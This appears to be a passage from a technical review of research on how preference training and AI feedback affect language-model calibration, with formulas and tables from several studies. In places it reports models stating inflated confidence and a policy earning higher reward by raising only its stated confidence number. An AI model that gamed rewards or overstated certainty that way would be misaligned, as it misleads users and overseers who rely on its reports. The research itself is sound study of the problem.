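As the share of labels favouring A over B approaches 100%, the reward gap that fits them grows without limit. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that if A always beats B, the best possible model never gives answer B, however large the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ is, because an infinite reward gap outweighs any finite penalty.

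This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A and a dataset contains three labels for the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three favour A. Many preference datasets have just one label per pair, so every recorded preference looks unanimous. Inconsistency then appears only across pairs, such as when a judge prefers the cautious answer in one pair and the bold answer in a similar one. If the network can't fit each pair separately, it has to fit a compromise between these labels, which keeps the reward gap finite, though the gap can grow larger when the labels are more consistent.

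Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO is more exposed to this problem than RLHF with a separate reward model. Developers usually restrain the reward model during training, so it never reaches the infinite scores that would fit its labels best. This keeps the final model closer to its starting point. DPO has no separate reward model to restrain, though stopping its training early can still limit the damage.

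Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), defines an answer's reward as the probability that it beats an answer drawn from a fixed model, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the fixed model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and A always beats B. Half the time, A is compared with itself, which counts as a 50% chance of winning, so its reward is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$. B's reward is 0.25. The gap is 0.5, and the odds of A over B after training are $e^{0.5/\beta}$, which is close to even when $\beta$ is large.

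The table compares the final probability of A under the two methods with $\beta = 0.5$ and equal starting odds.

| Labels that favour A | RLHF or DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.775 | 0.574 |
| 95% | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.731 |

Raising $\beta$ to 5 leaves the 1 in the last row unchanged but lowers the IPO figure to 0.525. A given $\beta$ restrains the model more under IPO because the rewards are smaller, so the main point is that the IPO column has a limit below 1.

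Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with three or four possible answers and no language model. When one answer was preferred to both others, DPO gave it all the probability at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the starting point when $\beta$ was large. However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO's loss controls the ratio of the two answers' probabilities in a pair but not each probability itself. Both answers could become ten times less probable without changing the loss, with the lost probability going to text that appears in no pair.

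### Ideal solutions and real training

The formulas above describe where training would end if it ran to completion and the network could represent any set of probabilities. Real training usually stops earlier. AlpacaFarm's PPO models, for example, performed best well before the end of their training runs. A model whose training stops partway may be much less extreme than the formulas suggest.

A network's limits can have the opposite effect. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks where a checker accepts or rejects each output. As $\beta$ shrinks, the ideal model drops the rejected outputs and keeps the accepted ones in their original proportions. If three correct solutions start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, they should remain in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. A real network often can't represent this distribution. With a small $\beta$, the objective then favours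 a model whose outputs are almost always accepted, and the easiest way to achieve that is to concentrate probability on a few outputs that the checker accepts.

The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. It would explain how training can narrow a model's answers even when all correct answers earn the same reward, and why agreement among sampled answers could rise by more than the exponential formula implies.

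### Do consistent AI labels cause overconfidence?

Judge models often contradict themselves less than people contradict each other. Consistent labels lead to larger reward gaps, which lead to more extreme probabilities. This suggests that AI feedback should make models more overconfident than human feedback does. This is an inference from the mathematics, not an experimental result, and it depends on several conditions that may not hold.

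AI labels may be less consistent than this explanation assumes. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) treats noisy and inconsistent labels as a central problem of AI feedback. Judges are inconsistent, for instance, when they change their verdict after the answers swap places. A pool of different judges can also disagree as much as people do.

For preference training to undo calibration, the judge must also be more consistent than it is accurate. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) represents human and AI labels as random draws from two different preference probabilities. A judge might choose the same answer 95% of the time where people are split 65–35. High confidence in a model trained on those labels would be justified if that answer were right 95% of the time, but the model would be overconfident if the answer were right only 70% of the time.

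The odds also depend on the KL coefficient $\beta$. They are set by the reward gap divided by $\beta$, so doubling both every gap and $\beta$ leaves the ideal model unchanged. A developer who adjusts $\beta$ separately for each set of labels may therefore unintentionally cancel much of the effect of differences in consistency. In AlpacaFarm, the noisy pool's labels implied smaller gaps than the human labels, but AlpacaFarm also used a $\beta$ only a tenth as large for them, so in theory the noisier labels had the stronger effect.

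Zephyr's miscalibration after DPO on GPT-4's labels is consistent with the inference. But the comparison doesn't include a matching model trained on human labels, so DPO itself could be the cause, regardless of who supplied the labels.

A direct test would vary only the consistency of the labels and measure calibration. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) comes fairly close. It studies Llama 3.1 8B trained on noisy preference labels with DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC, but it measures how often the trained model ranks the better answer higher in new pairs. A model can rank every pair correctly with a reward gap of 0.1 or of 10, so this accuracy doesn't show how label noise affects confidence.

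## How much does tuning damage the probabilities a model gives its answers?

Tuned models usually have worse-calibrated token probabilities than their base models, but the rise in expected calibration error (ECE) ranges from about 2 percentage points to more than 30. Researchers disagree about which training stage causes the increase. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions.

### The first before-and-after comparisons

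Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models were well calibrated on many tests, including MMLU and even TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

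As a quick extra experiment, the researchers tested an assistant that Anthropic had trained from these base models with human feedback. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but one adjustment largely fixed them on three different tests. The adjustment is a temperature $T$, which changes the probability $p_i$ of each option to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly. At $T = 2.5$, the value Kadavath and colleagues used, a 95–5 split between two options becomes 76–24. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

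A single temperature adjustment worked, which suggests that training had mostly sharpened the probabilities without changing which answers the model favoured. For example, a bonus for familiar text can square every starting probability, and a temperature of 2 would undo that exactly. Changing the temperature can't repair a model that has learned to prefer particular wrong answers. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might do damage that a temperature adjustment can't fix.

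The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match significantly worse. The plots don't separate the stages of post-training. People supplied preference feedback, but for safety-related prompts the reward also included GPT-4's grades of answers against written rubrics, so this RLHF result involves some AI feedback.

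Developers have mostly stopped publishing such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any. Later evidence comes mainly from outside researchers testing open models.

### Synthetic and human-written examples

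Zhu and colleagues followed one base model, LLaMA 7B, through supervised tuning and then PPO. For supervised tuning, they compared samples of equal size from two datasets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca from 175 human-written tasks. Volunteers wrote OpenAssistant, from which the researchers took 11,000 short English exchanges.

They also compared two ways of training. Full tuning changes every weight in the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights $W$ and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices:

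$$W' = W + BA$$

With Zhu and colleagues' settings, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million frozen weights and 65,536 trainable ones. Each training run made three passes (epochs) through the data. The researchers measured ECE on predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

Full tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and OpenAssistant harmed it less. On MMLU, one epoch of OpenAssistant improved calibration over the base model's, perhaps because the model had become better at following instructions, but further epochs made it worse. With LoRA, extra epochs typically changed the ECE by only about 0.001. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so changes in accuracy probably don't explain the rise in ECE.

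Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant because its answers are less varied. Alpaca's answers do cluster more tightly by meaning, but the two datasets also differ in tasks and style, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic text.

Supervised tuning uses a proper loss, but that doesn't guarantee calibration here, because Alpaca doesn't resemble exam questions and the model trains on the same small dataset three times. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that extra epochs of supervised tuning raised token probabilities for most outputs, whether or not the outputs had improved. By contrast, longer pretraining generally improved calibration in Zhu and colleagues' tests of Pythia, a family of small base models.

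For the preference stage, Zhu and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4's rankings of answers to Alpaca instructions, then ran PPO for three epochs on the model already tuned on Alpaca. Its ECE didn't rise noticeably, and more epochs of PPO made no difference. They conclude that RLHF has little effect on the calibration of a model that has already had supervised tuning, though they used rankings from GPT-4 rather than from people.

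Calibration may have stayed stable because the PPO stage also used LoRA, which had limited the harm from supervised tuning. PPO may also have changed the model too little to harm its calibration, but the paper doesn't report how much PPO improved the answers, which would help test this explanation.

### Results that depend on the measure

In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) compared the base and tuned versions of seven open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on several multiple-choice tests. Tuning sometimes improved calibration, as measured by expected calibration error (ECE). It did so for two of the seven models, OLMo 7B and Qwen2 72B, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, and for Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU.

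The usual ECE considers only the model's top answer. Oh and Hwang also used static calibration error (SCE), which considers the probability of every option:

$$\mathrm{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_b \frac{n_{bk}}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b,k) - \mathrm{conf}(b,k)\big|$$

Here $K$ is the number of options, and $n_{bk}$ is the number of questions where option $k$'s probability falls in bin $b$. The accuracy term is the share of those questions where option $k$ is the right answer.

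Suppose a model always gives its first choice probability 0.7, its second choice 0.3 and the other two options 0. Suppose also that the first choice is right 70% of the time and each of the other three options 10% of the time. The ECE is 0 because the first choice's probability matches its accuracy. But the second choice's probability is 0.2 too high, and the last two are each 0.1 too low. If the model's choices are spread evenly over the letters, the SCE is the average of the four gaps, 0.1.

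In the cases where tuning had improved ECE, SCE rose or hardly changed. The results also depended on how Oh and Hwang read the model's confidence:

| Source of confidence | Effect of tuning on SCE |
|---|---|
| Combined score of all tokens in an option's text | Rose consistently |
| Lowest token score in an option's text | Fell by 1–6% in four cases, involving Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B |
| Probability of the option's letter | Rose for every model on every task |

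Oh and Hwang consider the last method the strictest, because the options often share much of their wording and the letters don't. They conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration when it is measured strictly. Their choice of measure is reasonable, but others are defensible too. They also report relative changes, which can make a small increase in error look large when the base model's error is very low.

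### Six recent models

A tuned model normally receives its prompts in a chat format, with special markers around each message, while a base model receives plain text, so a comparison between them can confuse the effect of training with the effect of the format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the two effects by testing tuned models in both formats. It compares the base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, using the probabilities of the option letters as confidence. The table gives the ECE for four of the models and the average for all six.

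| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Average of six | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Tuning raised the average ECE by 13.1 percentage points, and the chat format added another 2.7. Tuning also raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points, which would normally lower an overconfident model's ECE. In all three model families, tuning damaged the smaller model's calibration more than the larger one's. Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.42 in the chat format, where it was right 58% of the time. Its ECE would be about the same if it had assigned 100% probability to every answer it gave.

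The exact figures are uncertain because the test was probably small. Nearly all the published accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test had only 285 questions, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of around 0.04 or 0.05. The base models may therefore be better calibrated than they appear. The two-point rise for Llama 3.1 70B under a plain prompt could also be noise, but the rises for Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B are much too large for that.

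Second, the paper describes its ECE and Brier scores as covering all four options, but the figures in this comparison probably cover only the top answer. The tuned Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.416 in the chat format. Because it is right 58% of the time, it could score no higher than about 0.36 if the squared errors were averaged over four options.

The chat format may do more damage when models write their answers out. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked 22,267 trivia questions and measured confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95.

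| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

In Huang and colleagues' results, the chat format added more confident errors than the change of weights did for two of the three models. For Mistral, the change of weights added slightly more. They nevertheless conclude that the change of weights accounts for most of the increase in confident errors.

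Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models whether answers were right. With P(True), which takes the probability of the word "true" as the model's confidence, the average ECE was 0.096 for the base models and 0.288 for the tuned models in the chat format. However, some of the low ECEs among the base models mean little. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of only 0.021, but its Brier score was 0.188, the same as guessing at random with 25% confidence in every answer.

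### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a tuned model rates an answer as more likely to be right when the prompt presents it as the model's own. They call this ownership bias. For each MMLU question, they placed each of the four options in turn either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely that answer was to be right.

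| Confidence reading | Average extra confidence in the "own" answer | Average increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Choice from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

Only one option can be right, so the confidences in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the total was 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the assistant's and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. The models were overconfident in both cases, but much more so about answers presented as their own. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with 8 to 22 points of extra confidence.

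This is the opposite of what sycophancy would produce, since a sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. That would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, but in this test the researchers inserted all four options, including those the model would have rejected.

The test doesn't entirely isolate the effect of ownership, because the prompts also differed in wording. For example, some asked about "your answer" and others about "the answer". Three of every four inserted answers were also wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every answer would tend to improve calibration. The bias also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and an open-ended version of MMLU, where the models judged one answer at a time, so the multiple-choice design isn't the only cause.

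Moving the answer into the user's message, without changing the model's weights, reduced the average ECE for P(True) from 0.288 to 0.190, about halfway to the base models' 0.096. As in Kim and Kang's experiments on prompts, part of the measured difference between a base model and its tuned version comes from how researchers ask for confidence.

### Which stage does the damage?

Zhu and colleagues found that supervised tuning damaged calibration and PPO added little further damage, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found that Mistral 7B became significantly miscalibrated only after DPO. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes overconfidence to preference training, specifically to preference collapse.

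Huang and colleagues measured confident errors at every stage of Tülu 3 8B, a model built from Llama 3.1 8B. Its answers averaged about three tokens at each stage, so differences in length hardly affect the comparison. The researchers emphasise that confident errors rose from 63 to 852. But confident right answers increased too, so the share of confident answers that were wrong is a better guide to calibration. That share should be below 5% in a calibrated model.

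| Version | Questions with a confident answer | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| After supervised tuning | 14.4% | 8.0% |
| After DPO | 24.1% | 11.6% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 28.5% | 13.5% |

Every stage made confident answers less reliable, and supervised tuning reduced reliability about as much as DPO did. The DPO row again mostly concerns AI feedback.

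In the Mistral line, the results depend more on the measure. With a threshold of 0.95, the number of confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO on GPT-4's labels. The supervised model wrote full sentences, and uncertainty about their wording kept nearly all of its answers below the threshold, so the fall doesn't mean that it became more cautious. With a threshold of 0.8, it made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

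Huang and colleagues try to avoid the effect of length by measuring the entropy of the first token, which fell from 3.15 in the base model to 1.98 after supervised tuning and 0.70 after DPO. But the first token of a full sentence may be a word such as "The", so low entropy there can mean that the opening is predictable, even if the model is unsure of the answer.

The paper reports 23, 38 and 63 confident errors in different places for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, apparently on the same questions. The tables consistently show that tuning increases confident errors, but they don't give a reliable estimate of by how much.

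### Supervised tuning as a repair

Supervised tuning can also improve calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started with the finished version of Qwen3 4B, which Alibaba had already trained with reinforcement learning. They trained it further in three separate ways, using the same data from seven tasks with known answers. They measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave the answer labels or, for open questions, the probability it gave "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct.

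| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Further supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |

According to the paper's abstract, DPO and GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable. But the only decline in the table is in DPO's AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Both methods lowered expected calibration error (ECE), partly because they raised accuracy. Supervised tuning did far better on both measures, as the theory of proper losses would predict.

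*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that GRPO improved accuracy more than supervised tuning did but left the model overconfident. According to the paper, this happened because the starting model's sampled answers already came with very high probabilities, so reinforcement learning had no well-calibrated samples to reinforce.

These results are compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that supervised tuning harmed calibration. Xie and colleagues started with an overconfident model, which had much room to improve, and trained it on the tasks they later tested. The training included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. Alpaca includes no such training, and LLaMA 7B was much better calibrated to begin with.

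The table compares the main differences between the studies.

| Difference | What the researchers used | How it could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Label source | GPT-4's judgements for both Zhu and colleagues' PPO and the Mistral model's DPO | Human versus AI labels can't explain why these two results differ |
| Weights trained | LoRA for the PPO model, all weights for the Mistral DPO model | LoRA may have limited the harm from PPO |
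| Training length | Three epochs in Zhu and colleagues' supervised runs | Repeating a small dataset increased the harm from supervised tuning |
| Starting point | A miscalibrated model before PPO, a better-calibrated one before the Mistral model's DPO, an overconfident one for Xie and colleagues | A well-calibrated model has more to lose, and an overconfident one has more to gain |
| Measure | Single-token probability for Zhu and colleagues, sampling agreement for Nakkiran and colleagues, whole-answer probability for Huang and colleagues | One stage may affect the choice of answer, while another affects only its wording |

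Both stages of tuning can evidently damage the model's probabilities, and the details of the training matter more than which stage it is. The PPO result is the weakest evidence on either side, because either LoRA or the poor starting point could have hidden an effect.

### Why base and finished models can't settle it

In Tülu 3, the share of confident answers that are wrong rises by 9.3 percentage points between the base model and the finished assistant, from 4.1% to 13.5%. Supervised tuning accounts for 3.9 of those points, DPO (the preference-training stage) for only 3.5, and the final reinforcement learning stage, which uses no preference labels, for 1.9. Many claims about preference training rest on this kind of comparison, which in Tülu 3 would include the effects of the other two stages.

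That final stage has become a larger part of training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3 8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model's average confidence rose during training, and its overconfidence score on a competition mathematics test rose from 0.312 to 0.362. In a finished model, overconfidence from correctness rewards would look the same as overconfidence from preference labels.

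Even measuring a model just before and after DPO shows the damage for only one training recipe. The supervised stage determines how well calibrated the model is when DPO begins, and the same preference pairs might do more or less harm to a different starting model. None of these studies compares token probabilities between matching models, one trained on human labels and the other on AI labels, so we can't yet tell whether the source of the preferences caused the measured damage.

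## Why do preference-trained models say they are surer than they should be?

In 2023, asking assistants to state their confidence seemed to avoid the damage that tuning does to their probabilities. Tian and colleagues gave five finished assistants trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA, and asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was correct. In a variant, the assistant gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the one it rated most probable. Among those tested, GPT-4 and Claude had received some AI feedback as well as human feedback.

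Many of these assistants do not provide token probabilities, so the researchers compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-4.

| Question set | Sampling agreement | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
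| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

The well-known finding that using a model's stated confidence halves calibration error depends largely on asking the model for extra guesses. With a single guess, expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 69% on TriviaQA but by only 8% on SciQ and 21% on TruthfulQA. Tian and colleagues took the idea of extra guesses from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't improve calibration.

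The result also varied between models. For Claude 1, stated confidence had a higher ECE than sampling agreement on both SciQ and TruthfulQA. For Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, stated confidence had half the ECE of sampling agreement but a worse Brier score, even after the researchers rescaled both signals. The comparison may also make stated confidence look better than it is, because tuning can make a model repeat its answers across samples, which makes agreement a weaker measure of confidence.

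Later studies, such as Kim and Kang's, haven't found either signal to be consistently better calibrated, and the ranking can change with the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude only that stated confidence is "sometimes" better calibrated in tuned models. Comparing the two signals in a finished model also doesn't show how preference training affected either one.

### Before and after preference training

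In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two models before and after preference training, which used PPO for Llama 3 8B and DPO for Tülu 2 7B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and then rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The versions with only supervised tuning used a fairly wide range of scores, while the preference-trained versions mostly used the top few. The pattern was similar on five other question sets.

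To find out why, the researchers tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of answers, using a random high number (7 to 10) or low number (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher score, even if the answer was a rejected one. When the preferred answer had a low confidence number and the rejected answer a high one, the reward models chose the rejected answer much more often than they did without the confidence lines.

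Each prompt also included an instruction explaining the confidence scale. Without it, the bias was weaker but still present. The strength of the bias also varied between reward models.

One of the models tested was Tülu 2, scored with the reward that the DPO formula implies, so a higher reward for high confidence here means that DPO itself had shifted probability from low confidence scores to high ones. Tülu 2's DPO stage used UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4. AI feedback can therefore produce this bias without human raters, but the test doesn't show whether human labels produce more or less of it.

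A reward model's preference for high confidence can be reasonable, because if it can't check an answer, "Confidence: 2" is a hint that the answer is wrong. The preference becomes a problem when the model in training can earn a higher reward by raising only the stated number.

### Retraining the reward model

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies, neither of which needs an answer key. The first, PPO-M, corrects the reward model before PPO begins. It takes existing preference pairs and makes two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. The reward model then trains on this loss:

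$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(R(y_c, h) - R(y_c, l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(R(y_r, l) - R(y_r, h)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the reward score, $y_c$ is the preferred answer, $y_r$ is the rejected answer, and $h$ and $l$ are the high and low confidence scores. The first term trains the reward model to favour high confidence on the preferred answer, and the second to favour low confidence on the rejected one. Neither term compares the two answers, so the method relies on a reward model that can already rank them, and the model kept this ability after the retraining.

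The pairs came from 12 public datasets, with about 2,500 from each. Some have AI labels, as in UltraFeedback and CodeUltraFeedback, and others have human labels, as in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the HelpSteer datasets. The paper doesn't report results by label source. Where quality scores were available, the researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed widely, because a rejected answer may still be correct. In some mathematics pairs, for instance, both answers reach the same solution by different methods.

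### Adjusting the reward

The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO. A quarter of the single-turn prompts ask for a confidence score. For these, the program removes the score from the response and has the reward model rate the answer without it, which gives $\hat r$. It then calculates the final reward:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

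In this formula, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$, which was 2 in the main experiments, sets the strength of the adjustment. $\Delta$ is a running average of recent rewards. After each batch, the program multiplies the old average by 0.9 and adds 0.1 times the new batch's average. The table shows the rewards for a good and a poor answer when $\Delta$ is 1.

| $\hat r$ | Stated confidence | Adjustment | Final reward |
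|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.9 | +0.8 | 2.8 |
| 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 | 0.7 |

High stated confidence raises the reward when the answer scores above average and lowers it when the answer scores below. But the rule doesn't reward calibration as such. With $w = 2$, it simplifies to $r = \Delta + 2s(\hat r - \Delta)$, which is linear in $s$. Expected reward is therefore highest at complete confidence if the answer is expected to score above average, and at zero confidence if it is expected to score below. A confidence of 0.7 is never the best choice, even for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. Whether an answer counts as above average also depends on how the reward model scores it compared with answers to other prompts, not on whether it is correct.

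The simplified formula also shows a drawback. At zero confidence the reward is always $\Delta$, so a terrible answer gets the same reward as an average one, and the model has no incentive to write good answers. This may be why a larger $w$ reduced chat quality. As $w$ rose from 0.5 to 2, Llama's average ECE fell from 0.410 to 0.334, but its score on MT-Bench fell from 8.03 to 7.87.

### Results of the two remedies

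The next table averages the published results for Llama 3 8B over six question sets, with the model answering directly. The third row is a control in which PPO used the same confidence prompts as PPO-M but kept the ordinary reward model. Language models judged the answers in both chat tests, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard (a set of 500 technical requests).

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
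|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 | 7.87 | 13.7 |

Leng and colleagues' results for Llama mostly don't support their claim that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. Across direct and step-by-step answers, PPO had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the supervised model in 9 of 12 comparisons, probably because it also raised accuracy. For Mistral 7B, the other model they trained, average ECE on direct answers rose only from 0.396 to 0.401. The supervised models were already badly overconfident, so most of the overconfidence in these experiments predates preference training.

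The third row is better evidence that the reward model's bias matters. In ordinary PPO, no prompt asked for a confidence score, so the bias had no score to affect. When some prompts did ask for one, ECE rose and AUROC fell almost to chance. This version was right on 10.5% of the GSM8K mathematics problems and had an ECE of 0.895 on them. Those figures add up to 1, so it gave practically every answer full confidence. PPO-M used the same prompts with a corrected reward model, and its average ECE was 0.084 lower.

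Both remedies reduced ECE with little change in accuracy or chat scores. In Mistral, PPO-M gave a lower ECE than PPO-C (0.327 against 0.353), whereas in Llama PPO-C did better. AUROC hardly changed with either remedy, so the models had mainly learned to state lower confidence rather than to recognise which answers were doubtful. On CommonsenseQA, for example, PPO-C cut Llama's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046, while AUROC went from 0.582 to 0.584.

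The researchers also added the PPO-M comparisons to the DPO loss, and this did improve the ranking. For a Mistral model answering directly, average ECE fell from 0.395 to 0.264 and AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.609. Further ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without confidence scores, lowered ECE to 0.325 but slightly reduced AUROC. About half of the improvement in ECE therefore came from more ordinary preference training, which counts against the view that such training always makes models overstate their confidence.

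### Do raters dislike hedging?

Preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so reward models must learn to favour high scores from something else. One candidate is the raters' attitude to phrases such as "I'm not sure". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this attitude in four datasets used to train an open reward model. They treat the comparisons in three of the datasets as human judgements, but the fourth has "synthetic" in its name, so the result doesn't reflect human judgements alone.

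Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The raters therefore seem to have preferred plain statements to both hedges and expressions of certainty. The effect of hedging is small, since a text with a hedge was the rejected one about 53% of the time. Hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways, which the counts don't correct for.

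The reward model showed a much stronger preference. Zhou and colleagues had it score questions about capital cities followed by only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a preference of more than 99% for the plain ones, while a 53–47 split corresponds to a gap of only 0.1. The exact scores may mean little because unfinished answers are unusual input for a reward model, but training can evidently turn a slight preference in the labels into a large penalty for hedging.

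In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base and supervised versions used more hedges than confident phrases, and the RLHF version did the opposite. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine assistants to express their certainty on exam questions, answers with confident phrases were wrong 47% of the time on average.

Leaving out hedges is enough to mislead people, because a model can sound certain without saying that it is. In a trivia game, participants relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, the same as for answers that began with a confident phrase. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers.

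There is less evidence about whether judge models also give hedged answers lower scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined WildBench, a chat test in which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. They think a judge following its rubric could score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts. They based this on the rubric's wording and did not test it experimentally. UltraFeedback's rubric, by contrast, included an instruction for GPT-4 to reward appropriate uncertainty. A proper comparison of human and AI feedback would have people and judge models grade the same answers with and without hedges.

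### The reward for guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, and admitting ignorance is worth 0. Developers who train and select models for high test scores will end up with models that guess, even if nobody dislikes hedging. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

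"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that even calibrated base models make things up. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong, because nothing else in the text helps it work out the date. Tuning could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but tests that grade answers only as right or wrong discourage this.

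Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering is worth

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

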